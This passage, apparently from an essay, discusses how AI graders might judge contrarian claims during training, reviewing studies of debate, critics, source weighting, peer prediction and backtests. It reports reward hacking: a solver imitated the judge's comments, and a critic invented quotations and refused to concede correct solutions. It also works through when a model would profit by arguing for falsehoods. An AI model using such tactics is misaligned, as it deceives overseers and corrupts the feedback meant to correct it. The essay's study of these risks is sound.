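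But Peter Duesberg's argument that HIV does not cause AIDS could have met the first three conditions too. Catching the error would have required a critic to bring up the patients who developed AIDS after transfusions of infected blood, and a judge able to see why they mattered.

Researchers have tested this kind of judging as debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know less than they do. In a study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Some judges read only the answer and its author's defence, while others also read a critic's response. The critic improved the judges' verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable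 difference in the other two.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In those cases, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters because systematic false positives did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one critique may be enough. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

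In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train one model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

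The critic also learned tricks. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. Against a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. It also stopped conceding, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because its reward was higher when the solver lost. A critic with the same reward in 1954 would have attacked the answer "46" and could have cited three decades of published studies.

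*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single advocate made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance.

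In this experiment the true statement was also the accepted one, so a successful debate moved people towards the consensus. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used COVID-19 and climate claims that had accepted answers, and its judges couldn't see the scientific articles the debaters could cite. Neither study tested whether a good argument can move a judge away from a mistaken consensus.

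People checking a model also tend to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, learned that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many assumed the answer was confirmed when they found no evidence against it.

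The two groups in the experiment were right 73% and 74% of the time, and copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. The 73% group also had a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4, which didn't help. If people like these judged contrarian answers, they would probably approve many that were well written but false, especially on obscure subjects where a search finds no contrary evidence.

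### Weighing sources instead of counting them

A grader could also give some documents more weight than others. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, work out the best weights for combining the answers of several language models, and the arithmetic also applies to documents. If a question has K possible answers and a source is right with probability x, its vote should have the weight

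ln[(K − 1) · x/(1 − x)].

With two possible answers, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The more accurate source therefore outweighs five of the less accurate ones, but not six.

This formula assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. The studies confirming 48 chromosomes did not, because many researchers expected that result. Suppose such a study had a 95% chance of reporting 48 if the true number was 48, and a 90% chance if it was 46. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds in favour of 48 by only 1.056, and 40 confirmations multiply them by about 8.7. If one paper using a new method reports a result that is 100 times as likely under 46 as under 48, it outweighs all 40, and even starting odds become about 11 to 1 in favour of 46. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why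 a grader should check how each source reached its answer.

A grader should also check whether the publisher has replaced a guideline, whether a journal has retracted a paper, and whether a newer page contains new data or only repeats an older one. Simply trusting the newest pages would have helped with compression stockings in June 2009, but it would have favoured cold fusion in April 1989.

Weighting can't use unpublished evidence. In 1954, a grader using it would have had little evidence against the textbooks besides Painter's remark about his clearest cells. But in 1956, weighting would have let the grader accept Tjio and Levan's counts without waiting for new textbooks.

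People can game the weights a grader gives its sources by building websites that look independent. A model can also exploit these weights if the grader consistently overrates some kind of document. For example, if the grader trusts any paper with a large table of data, training will favour claims that appear in such papers, whether or not the data are sound.

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

All the designs so far need a judge who can assess evidence. Peer prediction instead compares what different people or models say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes the best-known version for finding knowledge held by a minority. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

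Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes when it isn't. Everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Each person then treats their own hunch as evidence.

| Answer | Share of people | Chance they give Philadelphia | Share they expect to say yes |
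|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 60% | 78% |
| No | 40% | 20% | 66% |

For example, someone who says yes gives Philadelphia a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, so they expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. Everyone's predictions average 73.2% yes and 26.8% no, but the actual vote is 60% yes and 40% no. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, and it is correct, although a majority vote would have chosen Philadelphia.

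The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* found that it did less well on American football games, predicting 51.4% correctly against 53.9% for majority vote. Among experts, it was slightly ahead, at 60.2% against 59%. The rule needs a minority who know something and also know that most people don't, and few football fans have such knowledge about next week's game.

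It would probably have failed on the chromosome question too, because even the scientists who had counted 46 didn't trust their counts and would have voted for 48. Asking them what they had seen in their clearest cells might have worked better.

The rule can also pick a fringe claim. If 5% of people deny that HIV causes AIDS and everyone expects only 2% to deny it, denial is surprisingly popular. Perfectly rational voters who shared the same background knowledge would not produce this result, but real people might. A group could also deliberately make its own answer surprisingly popular by predicting very few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by rewarding people for accurate predictions.

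### Peer prediction with language models

Language models seem to gain less from the surprisingly popular rule than human crowds do. Ai and colleagues estimated each model's prediction of other models' answers from how its own answers had matched theirs on many questions. They proved that, in their setting, the right answer's average lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the rule. They argue that the rule corrects a bias in human crowds, which underestimate how many people will give the true answer, and that this bias is weaker in language models. A reversed version of the rule did beat majority voting. But their main proofs assume that the models' mistakes are independent once the right answer is fixed, which is unlikely if the models were all trained on the same textbooks.

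Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used another form of peer prediction in training. It scores model A by how much A's answer helps a third model, the "expert", to predict model B's answer:

score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If the expert gives B's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading A's answer and 0.5 after, A scores log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If A's answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.1, A scores about −0.69.

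The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Peer prediction worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

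This is good evidence that the method can undo deliberate deception when the other models mostly answer honestly, but not that it can correct a mistake they share. If every other model wrongly answers "48", then "48" is the answer that best predicts what they will say. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, models do best when they all report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong.

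A longer answer, such as "Textbooks give 48, but the clearest cells show 46", could score well because it also helps the expert predict less informed models' answers. But it would earn that score by reporting the consensus, not by giving the correct number. The proofs also don't cover collusion between models, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### A backtest with a frozen index

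Developers could compare these designs on old disputes that later evidence has settled. A fair backtest would have five steps:

1. Choose a date and freeze the search index, so that the grader sees only pages as they stood then.
2. Collect contrarian claims that people had published by that date, before looking up what happened to them.
3. Have specialists label each claim as later vindicated, still false or still open, and set the open ones aside.
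4. Match each vindicated claim with several false ones from the same field and year, with similar publications and equally eminent authors.
5. Have the grader score answers for and against each claim.

With an index frozen in July 2009, for instance, the claim that compression stockings don't prevent clots after a stroke would count as vindicated. It would be matched with claims that also challenged a standard treatment on the basis of one new trial, but that later trials refuted. The order of the steps matters because people remember vindicated claims, such as those about ulcers and quasicrystals, but forget most failed theories.

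Even with a frozen index, a grader's training text can reveal how the dispute ended. That text should also stop before the chosen date, which rules out today's leading models for most famous reversals. Developers could use recent reversals instead, or train a grader only on old text. They should also run the grader without any documents. If it still scores the vindicated claims higher, its training text may have revealed the outcome.

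The test needs far more false claims than true ones. Even if a grader credits none of 300 false claims, its actual error rate on such claims could still be as high as about 1%.

Suppose a backtest compares two graders on 100 vindicated claims and 100 false ones. The cautious grader credits 20 of the vindicated claims and 1 of the false ones, so 119 of its 200 verdicts are correct. The open-minded grader credits 80 and 10, so 170 of its verdicts are correct. Outside the test, however, most contrarian claims are false. The table shows how many correct verdicts each grader would give on 1,000 contrarian claims.

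| Share of contrarian claims that are true | Always side with the sources | Cautious grader | Open-minded grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 980 | 974 | 898 |
| 10% | 900 | 911 | 890 |
| 30% | 700 | 753 | 870 |

If 2% of the claims are true, the open-minded grader credits 16 of the 20 true claims, and the cautious grader credits only 4. But the open-minded grader also credits 98 false claims, so it is less accurate overall than a grader that never credits dissent. It is the most accurate of the three only when more than 13% of the claims are true.

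Training can also lower the share of a model's contrarian answers that are true, which moves the model up the table. If the grader starts to reward dissent, the model will probably dissent more often, including with weaker claims that it would not have made before. A grader that works well when 30% of contrarian answers are true could then be grading answers of which only 2% are true. Developers should therefore repeat the backtest with answers from a model that has been trained against the grader.

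### Would models learn to argue for falsehoods?

The main objection to rewarding good arguments is that a model could learn to write convincing ones for false claims. Suppose agreeing with the sources always earns 1 point, and the grader credits 80% of true departures and 10% of false ones, like the open-minded grader. If a departure has probability p of being true, its chance of credit is 0.1 + 0.7p. If credit is also worth 1 point, a departure always earns less on average than agreement, even when it is certain to be true, so the developer has to make credit worth more. At 2 points, departing earns more on average if p is above about 57%, which is close to the right threshold.

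Now suppose the model learns to argue so well that the grader credits half of its false departures. The expected reward becomes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3p), which is more than 1 whenever p is above zero, so the model would get the most reward by contradicting its sources on every question.

The experiments give this worry some support. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to impersonate the judge. Qiu and colleagues found that AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judges' size.

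One reply is to train a critic alongside the judge, which kept the mathematics judge reliable. But Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones outside mathematics. They also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. They expect players trained by debate to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

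Another reply is that the truth may be easier to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. It used subjective questions, though, and a model trained on 1954 textbooks would have believed that humans have 48 chromosomes. But in panels made up of copies of one AI judge, Carro and colleagues found that a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The effect reversed in panels of different models.

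A more practical answer is for the grader to credit only evidence that a program can check, such as by searching a cited paper for the exact words of a quotation or rerunning a calculation on published data. That would catch the invented quotations in the mathematics debates, but not a one-sided selection of real ones, which is how people argue for most fringe claims.

Developers can also choose not to reward dissent. If the grader only marks a well-argued departure "unsettled", and the algorithm leaves that answer out of the comparison, a persuasive falsehood earns no direct reward. The model won't learn to depart from its sources more often, but it will keep more of its existing willingness to do so. That seems the safer choice when a grader can't yet distinguish a dissenter who was right, like Marshall, from one who was wrong, like Duesberg.
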